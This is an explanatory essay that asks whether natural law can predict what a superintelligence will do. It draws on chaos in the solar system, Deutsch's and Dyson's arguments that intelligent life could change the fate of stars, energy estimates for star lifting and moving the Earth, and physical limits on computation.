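# Can natural law predict what superintelligences will do?

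## What it takes to predict something from natural law

Law-based prediction means forecasting what a system will do by applying physical laws to its present state. Astronomers can use it to date a solar eclipse centuries ahead, but nobody can use it to work out whether a person sitting in a room will have left an hour from now, even though the same laws of motion and gravitation apply. The reason it works so well for some systems and hardly at all for others matters for predicting a superintelligence, which is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, whatever it is made of.

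Eclipses show how well prediction from natural law can work. *Five Millennium Canon of Solar Eclipses* (Espenak and Meeus 2006) maps all 11,898 solar eclipses between 2000 BCE and 3000 CE. An eclipse's location is harder to predict than its date, because the Moon's shadow falls on a turning Earth whose rotation rate varies slightly. Astronomers correct for this with ΔT, the difference between uniform time and the time kept by Earth's rotation. According to NASA's *Accuracy of Eclipse Predictions*, ΔT is about 15 hours around 2000 BCE, enough to shift an eclipse by some 226 degrees of longitude. For future years, ΔT is an estimate. A formula reproduced by EclipseWise gives it a standard error of roughly 1,900 seconds for the year 3000, or nearly 8 degrees of longitude. An astronomer can therefore predict the day of an eclipse a thousand years ahead and still misplace its path by several hundred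 kilometres.

### Laws, a starting state, and nothing else

Predicting something from natural law requires the right laws, the state of the system at some moment, and the assumption that nothing left out of the description will interfere.

A small error in a law can greatly change a long-range prediction. General relativity adds only 0.43 arcseconds a year to the slow turning of Mercury's orbit. Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System Stable?*, reports that in simulations with this correction, Mercury's orbit stretches far enough to allow a collision in about 1% of possible futures over the next 5 billion years. Without the correction, the chance of a planetary collision rises to 60%, because Mercury's orbit turns at a rate closer to that of Jupiter's orbit and the two fall more easily into a resonance that stretches Mercury's orbit.

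Astronomers need to know very little about the starting state to predict how planets will move. Laskar calls planetary motion one of the best-modelled problems in physics, because with few exceptions astronomers can treat each planet as a point with a mass. Three numbers give its position, three its velocity and one its mass, so eight planets require 56 numbers. The pull of a distant, nearly round body depends almost entirely on how much matter it contains, so astronomers can ignore the oceans, the weather and everything that people are doing on the surface. Friction has little effect. In the 1780s Pierre-Simon Laplace, working by hand from Newton's law, built a theory of Jupiter and Saturn that agreed with Babylonian observations from 228 and 240 BC to within an arcminute.

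Such simplifications work only for a limited time. Laskar can ignore the mass that the Sun loses over the span he studies, but *Terminal instability of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss* (2026) argues that, much later, uneven mass loss breaks up the orbits of the outer planets.

Nobody has found a comparably short list of variables for predicting what a person will do. A human body contains more than 10²⁷ atoms, and what a person does next depends on how some of the atoms in her head are arranged. A modeller might hope to describe each neuron with a few numbers, as astronomers treat a planet as a point. Heninger and Johnson explain in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* why this may fail. If a neuron amplifies small differences within it, the modeller has to model its proteins, and if the proteins do the same, their atoms. The paper leaves open how detailed a model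 of the human brain has to be.

The assumption that nothing interferes gets the least attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* illustrates it with Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer when the football starts on television. The start of the game is enough to send him there unless his phone rings with tragic news, an asteroid is about to hit the house, or he decides not to go. The list of exceptions has no natural end, and it includes Ted's own decision, which is what the forecast was meant to predict.

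Physicists avoid the endless list by describing everything at once, but the description must then cover a large region. Influences can arrive at the speed of light, so a forecast for one month requires the state of a sphere one light-month in radius. For a one-hour forecast about the person in the room, the sphere reaches past the orbit of Jupiter. The philosopher Jenann Ismael, whose argument the encyclopedia reports, points out that even a complete description needs the added clause "and nothing else". Newtonian mechanics, for example, sets no top speed and permits a body to accelerate so violently that it disappears to infinity in a finite time. Run in reverse, the same solution describes a body that arrives from infinity without having been anywhere in the world beforehand.

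Astronomers make this assumption too, and it can skew their forecasts. Most long-range simulations treat the solar system as isolated. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, added passing stars and ran thousands of simulations of the next 5 billion years. The odds that Mercury's orbit becomes unstable rose by 50 to 80%, and Pluto, which was stable in the isolated models, had a 5% chance of becoming unstable. In one simulation, a star with a quarter of the Sun's mass passes within 55 times the Earth–Sun distance, and the solar system eventually loses Pluto and every inner planet. Forecasts of the Sun's own future also assume that nothing will interfere, though living things might.

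### What the laws settle and what anyone can work out

Reasoning from the success of astronomy, Laplace wrote in 1814 that "nothing would be uncertain" to an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could analyse all of it. This Laplacean intelligence has shaped discussions of prediction ever since. It has also confused them, because it combines three claims that need not all be true together: that the laws determine an event, that a predictor inside the world could compute it, and that someone can forecast it in practice.

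Determinism holds if the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, logically entails everything that happens afterwards. It can be true even if nobody knows that state or can do the calculations. Whether our world is deterministic remains an open question. Most physicists read quantum mechanics as indeterministic, but David Bohm developed a deterministic version. Classical physics may not be fully deterministic either. The philosopher John Norton described a frictionless dome of a particular shape on which a ball, at rest at the top, may start to slide at any moment and in any direction without breaking Newton's laws. Critics reply that the dome is not a proper Newtonian system.

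Outside Laplace's thought experiment, anything that computes a prediction is an embedded predictor, meaning that it is part of the world it predicts. It would therefore have to forecast its own memory and calculations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as settled that no embedded predictor, finite or even infinite, could have enough computing power to work out the whole actual future of a world like ours. Announcing a forecast can also make it wrong, most clearly when a device reads the forecast and does the opposite. Forecasting a small part of the world avoids the worst of these problems, but it may still be intractable, meaning that nobody can compute it in practice, because a needed variable is missing or the calculation is too large.

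A process can also be predictable without being deterministic. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, no law determines when a particular radium atom will decay, but a physicist can predict with great confidence that half the radium in any visible lump will have decayed after about 1,600 years.

Even specialists can confuse determinism with predictability. *Beyond planetary chaos thanks to geology*, a page from IMCCE, the Paris institute where Laskar works, concludes that Laplace's determinism does not apply to the solar system because the solar system is chaotic. But the equations in Laskar's simulations are as deterministic as any Laplace wrote down. Chaos makes forecasts with these equations fail when the measurements are imperfect.

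### How a 15-metre error grows

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. The standard illustration is a billiard table with a round obstacle in the middle. Two balls that set off in almost the same direction stay close while they bounce off the straight cushions, but each collision with the curved obstacle widens the angle between their paths, and after a few collisions they are moving in unrelated directions.

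The solar system behaves like this over very long times. Laskar (1989), in *A numerical experiment on the chaotic behaviour of the Solar System*, established it by following the slow deformation of the planets' orbits in place of the planets themselves. The averaged equations had more than 150,000 terms, but they let his computer advance in steps of 500 years, and so cover 200 million years in a few hours. As a rule of thumb, an error in position multiplies by ten every 10 million years:

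$$d(t) \approx d_0 \times 10^{\,t/10\ \text{million years}}$$

Suppose the initial error $d_0$ in Earth's position is 15 metres. The error grows to 150 metres after 10 million years and to 15,000 kilometres, more than Earth's diameter, after 60 million years. After 100 million years it is 150 million kilometres, the distance from Earth to the Sun, and the calculation no longer shows which side of the Sun Earth will be on. Laskar gives the same figures for 10 and 100 million years in his 2012 review.

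Better measurement helps less than one would expect. Under the formula, a measurement ten times as precise adds 10 million years, and one a million times as precise adds 60 million. Asteroids make the real gain far smaller. *The chaotic orbits of asteroids and Earth* (Fitzgerald 2011) describes later work by Laskar's group, which found that close encounters between asteroids, especially Ceres and Vesta, disturb the planets enough to limit reliable solutions for Earth's orbit to about 60 million years. Past that point, each tenfold improvement adds only 50,000 years, according to a set of lecture slides (Laskar 2011), so cutting the initial error from 15 metres to 15 millimetres moves the limit from 60 million years to 60.15 million.

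Astronomers still disagree about whether passing stars shorten the period over which Earth's orbit can be known. *Passing Stars as an Important Driver of Paleoclimate* (Kaib and Raymond, 2024) estimated that they shorten it by a further 10%. *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions* (Zeebe and Hernandez, 2025) used a fuller model, which included the Moon's effect and the slight flattening of the Sun, and found no influence over the past 56 million years in more than 400 simulations. The fuller model is more trustworthy for that period, but its findings don't change the results for the next 5 billion years, which allow far more time for a very close encounter.

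None of this depends on who is forecasting. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) illustrates this with a simple rule: a number is squared, 1.9 is subtracted, and the process repeats. A forecast with a starting error of one ten-billionth holds for 49 steps, and making that error a million times smaller extends the forecast only to 74. The paper concludes that superintelligent machines might be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict a system left to itself, but an agent that intervenes may still be able to control the outcome. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay points out that expert pinball players don't foresee the ball's path minutes ahead, but keep the ball in the parts of the table where they can control it.

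Some features of a chaotic system's future can still be predicted. When single trajectories became useless, astronomers turned to large collections of them. Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran 2,501 simulations of the next 5 billion years, each compatible with everything then known about the solar system. In 99% of them the planets keep moving much as they do now, and the 1% figure for Mercury comes from the rest. The giant planets move almost regularly throughout. The shapes of the inner planets' orbits wander at random, but over more than 500 million years the spread of those shapes follows a simple statistical law. So astronomers can't predict where on its orbit Earth will be in 200 million years, but they can be nearly certain that it will be orbiting the Sun at about its present distance. Similarly, for weather more than about ten days ahead, local averages from past years are a better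 guide than the best simulation.

Statistical forecasts work only if the statistics stay the same over time. Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably. The solar system has a mild example. Earth's orbit grows more and less elongated in a cycle of 405,000 years, which geologists use as a clock. According to *Applying Astronomical Solutions and Milanković Forcing in the Earth Sciences* (2024), researchers recently found that this cycle can become unstable, though it might have seemed a stable exception to the solar system's chaos. The problem seems much worse for a mind that learns, because the mind that produced last year's behavior differs from this year's.

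### The question for a superintelligence

A superintelligence would obey physical law like everything else. This has different implications for whether the laws determine its behavior, limit it, or help anyone calculate it.

Natural laws may well determine what superintelligences will do. If our world is deterministic, its state a thousand years ago already settled this, along with whether a person sitting in a room today will get up. But knowing that an outcome is settled doesn't help a forecaster work out what it will be.

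The laws of physics certainly limit what a superintelligence can do, however intelligent it is. These limits are constraints, meaning that they rule out some behaviours but don't determine which of the remaining ones will occur. A constraint can therefore be true and still uninformative. For example, because nothing travels faster than light, a person in a room now will be no more than about 1.08 billion kilometres away in an hour. That is certain, but it isn't enough to predict whether she will be in her chair or in the corridor.

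Whether she ends up in the chair or the corridor depends, in ordinary terms, on what she wants. The same holds for more capable minds. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Suppose two superintelligences run on identical hardware and draw the same power, but one has the final goal of proving theorems and the other has the final goal of preserving coral reefs. Both conserve energy and neither sends a signal faster than light, but within a year they will have done very different things. The difference lies in the detailed arrangement of their parts, the kind of detail an astronomer can ignore when predicting a planet's motion.

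Calculation is the hardest of the three to judge. A Laplacean intelligence could work out a superintelligence's goal, and everything that follows from it, from the positions of the particles, but human forecasters do not have those positions. A digital machine might be easier to predict than a brain in one respect, because engineers build computers to suppress small physical disturbances, and the same program with the same inputs normally gives the same result. However, a forecaster who relied on this would need the whole program and every input it will receive, and would then have to run it, or something equivalent, to see what it does. The laws of physics would guarantee that the copy behaves like the original, but they would not provide a shortcut like the one that lets an astronomer predict an eclipse in the year 3000 from a few dozen numbers. Even if a mind obeys every physical law,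 we may be able to infer little about its choices from those laws. How much we can infer depends on whether anything in physics narrows down what such a mind would want.

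## Why forecasts of the Sun and stars assume that nobody intervenes

Astronomers expect the Sun to shine steadily for about another 5 billion years, swell into a red giant, and end as a white dwarf, a small dense remnant that slowly cools. They base this on the theory of stellar evolution, which gives the temperature, colour, brightness and size of most kinds of star at each stage of their lives and agrees well with observations. The theory leaves out anything that living things might do to a star. Over billions of years, that omission may make the forecast wrong, although nobody has ever seen life affect a star.

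### Deutsch's argument about the Sun

The physicist David Deutsch, in chapter 8 of *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), starts from the standard forecast that if the Sun becomes a red giant, about a hundred times its present diameter, it will engulf and destroy the Earth. Any of our descendants still living here might do everything they could to prevent that. Present technology is far too weak, but Deutsch finds nothing in the theory of stellar evolution, or in the rest of known physics, that makes prevention impossible. Physicists know roughly how it could be done, by removing matter from the Sun, and people have several billion years to work out the details. If they succeeded, the theory's forecast for the Sun would be wrong, because the theory includes nuclear forces, gravity and pressure but leaves out life.

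Deutsch concludes that the colour of the Sun ten billion years from now depends partly on what people decide. The geology of Venus and the craters on the Moon don't affect it, but politics, wars and the way people treat their children do, because these influence what people come to know and how they use that knowledge.

This conclusion holds even if nobody ever alters the Sun, because Deutsch claims only that the outcome depends on our descendants' knowledge and choices. He expects them to control the Sun eventually, but admits that nobody can foresee their technology or wishes. They might emigrate or refrigerate the Earth instead. They might also interfere with the Sun long before their survival required it, to use its energy more efficiently or to quarry it for building material.

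Deutsch argues that being small doesn't rule out people having an effect on a star, because mass is a poor guide to influence. By his figures, the human race weighed about 10 million tonnes in the third century BC, when the Chinese built a wall of about 300 million tonnes. Plants produced all the oxygen in the atmosphere, about a thousand trillion tonnes. But the Sun is about two trillion times as massive as all that oxygen, so these examples don't prove that anyone could alter a star. Whether anyone could depends on how much energy it would take.

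### The far future of the universe

Physical eschatology is the branch of astrophysics that studies the far future of stars, galaxies and the universe. One of its founding works, Freeman Dyson's *Time without end* (1979), raised Deutsch's problem for the whole universe 18 years before Deutsch's book. Dyson wrote that the universe's long-range future can't be calculated in detail without including life and intelligence. He added that to work out how intelligent life might guide the development of the universe, physicists would have to consider its values and purposes, which most scientists of his time thought had no place in science. He didn't know, for example, whether intelligent beings in a universe that was going to collapse could redirect enough matter and energy to keep part of it expanding.

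Yet in his second lecture Dyson considers "the natural universe undisturbed by effects of life and intelligence". He assumes that the laws of physics never change and that physicists already know the relevant ones, then calculates how long natural processes take. The longest-lived stars burn out and cool within about 10¹⁴ years. Close encounters between stars pull planets like Earth away from their suns after about 10¹⁵ years.

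This is consistent with Dyson's first lecture, because an undisturbed universe is a useful baseline. In the later lectures he brings life back and asks whether it could survive forever on a finite store of energy, partly by hibernating. Even there he calculates what life could do and doesn't try to calculate what it will want. His stated aim is to find numerical bounds on the destiny of the universe, which he could do without knowing anyone's purposes.

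The Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković developed Dyson's point. Physical eschatology seems to have an ideal subject, he writes in *Entropy and Eschatology* (2002), because the universe is a closed system, with nothing outside to disturb it. But he argues that the field becomes a study of open systems once intelligent beings act on the universe deliberately. Such systems are open only relative to an astronomer's description, which includes stars and gas but no minds. Intelligent beings are still part of the universe, and a Laplacean intelligence would include their atoms in its calculation.

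In *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to the field's literature, Ćirković writes that physicists know the laws of physics fairly well and have tested them thoroughly, but that nobody has a deep, predictive theory of life and intelligence. Without such a theory, a forecaster has to assume a motive for intelligent beings. In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, Ćirković assumes that an intelligent community tends to maximise its total number of "observer-moments", the short stretches into which its members' lives can be divided. He then derives an upper limit on how many observers could exist at any time from the available energy. He says the actual number depends on social factors outside his study, and he calls the assumed motive highly uncertain.

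### How much energy it would take

Deutsch's argument fails if no civilisation could ever find enough energy to change the Sun. To escape from the Sun's surface, each kilogram of matter needs

$$\frac{GM}{R} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{11}\ \text{joules}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the Sun's mass and $R$ its radius. A tenth of the Sun's mass is about 2 × 10²⁹ kilograms, so lifting that much takes about 3.8 × 10⁴⁰ joules. The Sun gives off 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year. With no losses at all, its whole output could therefore remove a tenth of its mass in about 3 million years, which is less than a thousandth of the time left before it becomes a red giant.

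Engineers might lift gas from the Sun faster if they didn't rely on sunlight for energy. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Gabriel Harry, 2026) describes a way of fusing helium and hydrogen that yields 1.3 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram of fuel. Since the Sun consists mostly of hydrogen and helium, fusing one kilogram of lifted gas could in principle release enough energy to lift nearly 700 more.

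Harry also simulated a much slower project with MESA, a program astronomers use to model ordinary stellar evolution. A swarm of mirrors orbiting the Sun focuses some sunlight on a small patch of the Sun's surface, heating the gas there until it escapes. The mirrors remove 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, the rate that Scoggins and Kipping (2022), in *Lazarus Stars*, found best for prolonging life. Lifting that much gas takes at least 0.08% of the Sun's output, and Harry allows for about 1%. After 5.1 billion years, the Sun has lost 13% of its mass. A lighter star is dimmer, so Earth stays much longer in the habitable zone, the range of distances where a planet is neither too hot nor too cold for life.

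| Event in Harry's simulation | Sun left alone (billion years from now) | With star lifting (billion years from now) |
|---|---|---|
| Earth leaves the habitable zone | 1.7 | 9.2 |
| Sun runs out of hydrogen in its core | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Red giant reaches its greatest size | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| Sun becomes a white dwarf | 7.8 | 10.4 |

These figures support Deutsch's claim about the Sun's colour. Ten billion years from now, a Sun left alone will have been a white dwarf for about 2 billion years. If people had used the mirrors, it would still be swelling into a red giant. The mirrors would delay the red giant by 2.5 billion years but wouldn't prevent it, so saving the Earth permanently would take something more.

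According to *Starry Messages* (2010), most astronomers probably regard stellar engineering as impossible. Harry warns that a mirror swarm might not last, because it would need constant guidance to stop one collision from setting off a chain of others. These are serious doubts about engineering and upkeep, but Deutsch's argument needs only the weaker claim that physics allows the project, and the energy figures support that claim.

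Moving the Earth would take far less energy. In about 6.3 billion years the Sun will be 2.2 times as bright as it is now, and a planet 1.5 astronomical units away (one astronomical unit is the present distance from Earth to the Sun) would then receive as much sunlight as Earth does today. Widening Earth's orbit to that size takes

$$\Delta E = \frac{GMm}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a_1} - \frac{1}{a_2}\right) \approx 9 \times 10^{32}\ \text{joules}$$

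where $m$ is Earth's mass and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the old and new distances. The Sun gives off that much in under a month.

In *Astronomical engineering* (2001), Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams worked out how to take this energy from Jupiter. Their scheme uses a large asteroid or an icy body from the Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, with a mass of about 10¹⁹ kilograms. Engineers would put it on a long, narrow orbit that reaches about 650 astronomical units from the Sun. On the way in, the object would pass just ahead of the Earth, about 10,000 kilometres from the planet's centre. Its gravity would pull the Earth forward, so the Earth would gain energy and the object would lose it. On the way out, the object would pass Jupiter and regain the lost energy. A small correction at the far end of the orbit would set it up for another pass.

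The Earth would need about a million such passes, one every 6,000 years on average. Jupiter would move about 0.03 astronomical units closer to the Sun. The paper calls the general problem of planetary engineering "almost alarmingly feasible" and describes some of the risks. If a body 100 kilometres across hit the Earth, it would kill everything down to the bacteria. The Earth would also probably lose the Moon, unless the engineers used some of the passes to move it along with the Earth.

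### Chaos as a lever

The engineers in this scheme would use very little energy themselves. Korycansky and colleagues estimate the minimum at about 10²⁹ joules, mostly for correcting the object's course. The Sun gives off that much in under five minutes, and the Earth would gain nearly 9,000 times as much.

The engineers can steer the object with a small engine because small changes in its path have large effects later. About six weeks before it reaches the Earth, changing its speed by 100 metres a second can shift its arrival by almost three hours. A day before, the same effort comfortably allows shifts of only 10 to 100 seconds. Where the object goes after passing a planet depends on exactly how far away it passes. In a version of the scheme that also uses Saturn, engineers who controlled the distance from Saturn to within 100 metres would need a later correction of a few metres a second.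 Controlling it to within 10 centimetres could reduce that correction to about 10 centimetres a second. Because of the same sensitivity, someone who only watched the object, and knew its distance from Saturn less precisely, would soon be unable to predict its path.

Chaos, which the paper doesn't discuss, can also let a small action have a large effect. A deliberate shift in the Earth's position grows just as a measurement error does, about tenfold every 10 million years, so moving the planet 15 metres today could put it on the other side of the Sun in 100 million years from where it would otherwise have been.

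To use this lever, an agent has to know where a push will lead, so it faces the same limits as any forecaster. If its measurements of the Earth's position are 15 metres out, it can't use a 15-metre push to choose where the Earth will be 100 million years later. But it could keep the Earth on a chosen path by measuring and correcting often. If it measures the position to within 15 metres and corrects it every 10 million years, errors grow to only about 150 metres between corrections. The agent could then hold the Earth on its path for a billion years without ever forecasting more than 10 million years ahead. Real corrections would be messier, but control would still require a forecast only as long as the gap between corrections.

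If an agent like this chose a path for the Earth, anyone who knew that path could tell where the Earth would be in a billion years, which no astronomer can do now. Anyone else could no longer even assume that the Earth would stay at about its present distance from the Sun.

### Can anyone predict the choices?

The Sun's future could depend on people's choices and still be predictable. The tides depend on the Moon, but sailors can look them up years ahead because astronomers can predict the Moon's motion. The Sun's future is unpredictable only if nobody can predict the relevant choices. Deutsch assumes that nobody can when he writes that we can't foresee our descendants' technology or their wishes.

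The philosopher Karl Popper had already argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no scientific method can predict the course of history, because history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge and no scientific method can predict how our own knowledge will grow. The claim about knowledge is close to a point of logic. To say today exactly what mathematicians will prove in 2100, someone would have to write out the proof, and the discovery would then be made today. Popper thought that no predictor, human or mechanical, can work out its own future results before it gets to them.

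A discovery can greatly change behaviour even when goals stay the same. In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, Ćirković describes an imaginary civilisation that wants as many observer-moments as possible and believes its universe offers unlimited time and resources. It has no reason to hurry, so it puts off colonising space and devotes itself to art and the quality of life. Then its astronomers find that the universe's expansion is accelerating, which limits how long the civilisation can last and puts distant regions permanently out of reach. To achieve the same goal, it should now start colonising as soon as possible. A forecaster who knew exactly what this civilisation wanted but not what its astronomers were about to find would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

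Popper's argument rules out foreseeing the content of a discovery, but people can sometimes foresee that a discovery will come, or what it will let them do. Ćirković writes in his *Resource Letter* that our remote descendants, if there are any, will certainly find more efficient ways to survive than moving the Earth with asteroids. Deutsch expects them to control the Sun, though he doesn't know how. Both are guesses about the results of knowledge that nobody has yet, and Popper's argument doesn't show that such guesses must fail.

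The argument also applies only to the future knowledge of the predictor or its society. A teacher can predict much of what a pupil will know next year because the teacher already knows it. A superintelligence might likewise foresee discoveries that people have yet to make. People trying to forecast a superintelligence are in the pupil's position, so the argument applies most strongly to them. It would be weaker if the superintelligence had already learned everything relevant to a decision, because no later discovery could change its mind, but people would still have to find out what it knew and wanted.

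Even a forecaster who knew what a superintelligence wanted might not be able to predict the colour of the Sun. Suppose the forecaster is sure that whoever lives here in the far future will want to keep the Earth habitable. Those inhabitants could lift matter off the Sun, which would make it dimmer and postpone the red giant, or they could widen Earth's orbit. Harry also describes a plan to hang a shade in front of the Earth, large enough to hide even a red giant, and to light the planet with energy from fusion reactors floating in the atmospheres of the giant planets. By Harry's estimate, those planets hold enough fuel for about 9 million billion years. With a shade or a wider orbit, the Sun would still become a red giant on schedule, so the forecaster could confidently predict a habitable Earth without knowing the Sun's colour.

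### The ordinary forecast as a conditional one

Astronomers can object that their forecasts were always about what the Sun will do if nothing interferes, so interference would not prove them wrong. This is a good defence of stellar theory, and Deutsch puts his point too strongly when he blames the theory for the wrong answer. Harry's simulation used the ordinary physics of stars and added 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year to the variable for mass loss. Once someone supplies that number, astronomers can calculate the Sun's future as well as before. But they cannot get the number from the theory, because it depends on what somebody decides to do.

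This defence makes the forecast conditional, so predicting what will actually happen also requires an estimate of how likely the condition is to hold. Astronomers can make such estimates for some natural disturbances. For example, they can use the number of nearby stars and their speeds to estimate how often one will pass close to the Sun. They have no such statistics for decisions about whether to alter a star, because nobody has ever observed such a decision.

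Deutsch argues that a prediction of human extinction relies on a theory of human affairs, because it doesn't follow from the laws of physics. This is his reply to critics who would say that nobody is likely to intervene, because intelligent life will die out long before it could do anything to the Sun. Anyone who expects a red giant because war will finish off humanity has based an astronomical forecast on a theory of politics. Predictions of extinction by natural disaster also depend on what people do. The brightening Sun, for example, will make the Earth's surface uninhabitable in about a billion years, but only if nobody does anything about it. Deutsch adds that the pessimist would have to be right about every other civilisation in the universe too, or life will eventually affect stars somewhere.

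His reply refutes the idea that physics alone can settle the Sun's future, but it doesn't show that the ordinary forecast is likely to be wrong. Let $s$ be the chance that intelligent life survives long enough to alter the Sun, $c$ the chance that it then becomes able to, and $w$ the chance that it then chooses to. The chance that the Sun is left alone is

$$1 - s \times c \times w$$

If each of the three probabilities is 50%, the Sun has an 88% chance of following its natural course. If each is 90%, the chance falls to 27%. These values are only illustrations, and stellar theory gives no reason to prefer one set over the other.

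Over shorter periods, the choices matter much less. The Sun's entire energy output over the next thousand years could lift only about 0.003% of its mass off it. Someone forecasting the Sun's mass in the year 3000 can therefore ignore the choices of anyone whose only energy source is sunlight.

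## What physics forbids any mind, and what it leaves to choice

Energy limits how fast anyone can take a star apart, however clever they are, and similar constraints apply to thinking. A mind has to physically store, change and move information, which takes energy, space and time. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) calculates the resulting limits for an "ultimate laptop", an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre computer that runs as fast as physics allows. These limits depend on only a few constants of nature, so they apply however the computer is built.

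### Erasing, computing and storing

Erasing information produces heat. When a computer resets a bit to 0, it loses the record of whether the bit was 0 or 1 before, and that record passes into the random motion of nearby molecules. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit costs at least

$$E = kT\ln 2$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and $T$ is the temperature at which the computer gets rid of its heat. That comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, which is about room temperature, and a hundredth of that at 3 kelvin.

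The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second. A machine that captured all of it could therefore erase at most

$$\frac{3.8 \times 10^{26}}{2.9 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{47}\ \text{bits a second at 300 kelvin}$$

and 1.3 × 10⁴⁹ bits a second at 3 kelvin. But running cold takes an enormous machine. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) points out that the temperature that counts is that of the machine's own surface, and cold surfaces radiate very little. At 300 kelvin, a shell around the Sun could shed the Sun's whole output if its radius were 1.7 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. At 3 kelvin, barely warmer than the background radiation that fills space, its radius would have to be about half a light-year. Erasing 100 times as many bits would thus take about 300 million times as much surface. *Dyson Spheres* (2020),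 a review of research on such shells, also finds strongly diminishing returns from making them bigger.

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Flipping a bit loses none, because flipping it again restores it. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, by keeping its intermediate results, copying out the answer and then running backwards to its starting state. In practice, such a computer would still make errors and have to erase them. Landauer's limit therefore restricts how much information a mind can erase, including when it corrects errors, but not how much it can compute.

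Energy also limits speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy $E$ above its lowest possible level needs at least $\pi\hbar/2E$ seconds to reach a fully distinguishable state, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. If each logical operation is a change of this kind, a computer can perform at most

$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}\ \text{operations a second}$$

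Lloyd calculates that his "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer, could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second if it used all the energy in its mass, 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Dividing the work among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each one gets less energy and runs more slowly.

No real machine is likely to come near this figure. The laptop would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in 10 billion operations, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, storing about one bit per atom, could reach 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

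Physicists still treat the theorem as sound. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) calls it a fundamental bound. Its implications for computers are less certain. Jordan's *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (2017) describes quantum systems whose computing speed can grow without limit while their energy stays low. He argues that a cap on computing speed also requires limits on how densely a computer can pack information and how fast it can send it.

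Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on packing. A region of radius $R$ that contains energy $E$ can hold at most

$$I = \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. For one kilogram within a radius of 5 centimetres, this is about 10⁴² bits. Lloyd estimates that the ultimate laptop could actually store about 2 × 10³¹, and one bit per atom would give roughly 10²⁵. Bekenstein's limit rules out an endless memory in a mind of fixed size and energy. If such a mind keeps learning, it must eventually overwrite something, and then it has to pay Landauer's price.

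### Distance and the cosmic horizon

No signal travels faster than light, so a message takes at least $2R/c$ seconds to cross a mind of radius $R$. Crossing the 300-kelvin shell around the Sun would take about half an hour, and crossing the 3-kelvin shell about a year. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) considers a civilisation spread over a supercluster of galaxies, where a message would take 326 million years.

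This rules out a mind that is both very large and quick to act as a whole, but it doesn't determine whether a mind will give up size or speed. If every step of a mind's work depends on the results of the previous step everywhere else, it does better to stay small, even if it then has to run hotter. If it only wants happy beings to exist in many separate places, its parts hardly need to communicate, and it can be as large and cold as it likes.

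The expansion of the universe further limits travel and communication. Distant galaxies recede at a speed proportional to their distance, $v = Hd$, and in a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating, $H$ settles to a constant value. Galaxies at the distance $c/H$ then recede at the speed of light. This distance is the cosmic event horizon, and a signal sent today will never reach anything now beyond it. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman, 2000) puts the horizon at about 18 billion light-years. Galaxies that gravity doesn't bind to ours will also drift out of reach, so any civilisation can only ever use a finite amount of matter and energy.

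In a later paper, *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman derive a limit on the total information that any civilisation could ever store and process. According to *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009), this limit means that no civilisation could keep doubling its computing power every 18 to 24 months, as Moore's law describes, for more than 600 years. At one doubling every 18 months, computing power would grow by a factor of about 10¹²⁰ in that time.

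### Dyson's plan for endless thought

Dyson worked out his plan for surviving on finite energy before anyone knew that the expansion of the universe was accelerating. He assumed that a mind depends on how its parts are arranged, not on what they are made of, so it could move from flesh into something that works in the cold. He also assumed that an exact copy of a creature running at half the temperature would have the same experiences at half the speed. The copy would use a quarter of the power, and so half as much energy for each moment of experience.

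Getting colder isn't enough by itself. Dyson calculated that as a creature's temperature falls, the maximum heat it can radiate falls faster than the heat it produces, so below a certain temperature it could no longer cool itself. He proposed that the creature hibernate, thinking only part of the time but radiating heat all the time.

Suppose its temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake both fall in proportion to $t^{-p}$, where $t$ is the age of the universe. Then

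$$\text{experience} \propto \int t^{-2p}\,dt \qquad \text{energy used} \propto \int t^{-3p}\,dt$$

Experience grows without limit if $p$ is no more than 1/2, and the total energy stays finite if $p$ is more than 1/3. Dyson chose 3/8. At that value, a society that began at 300 kelvin would live at 0.3 kelvin and be awake a thousandth of the time when the universe is 100 million times its present age. He estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could continue forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

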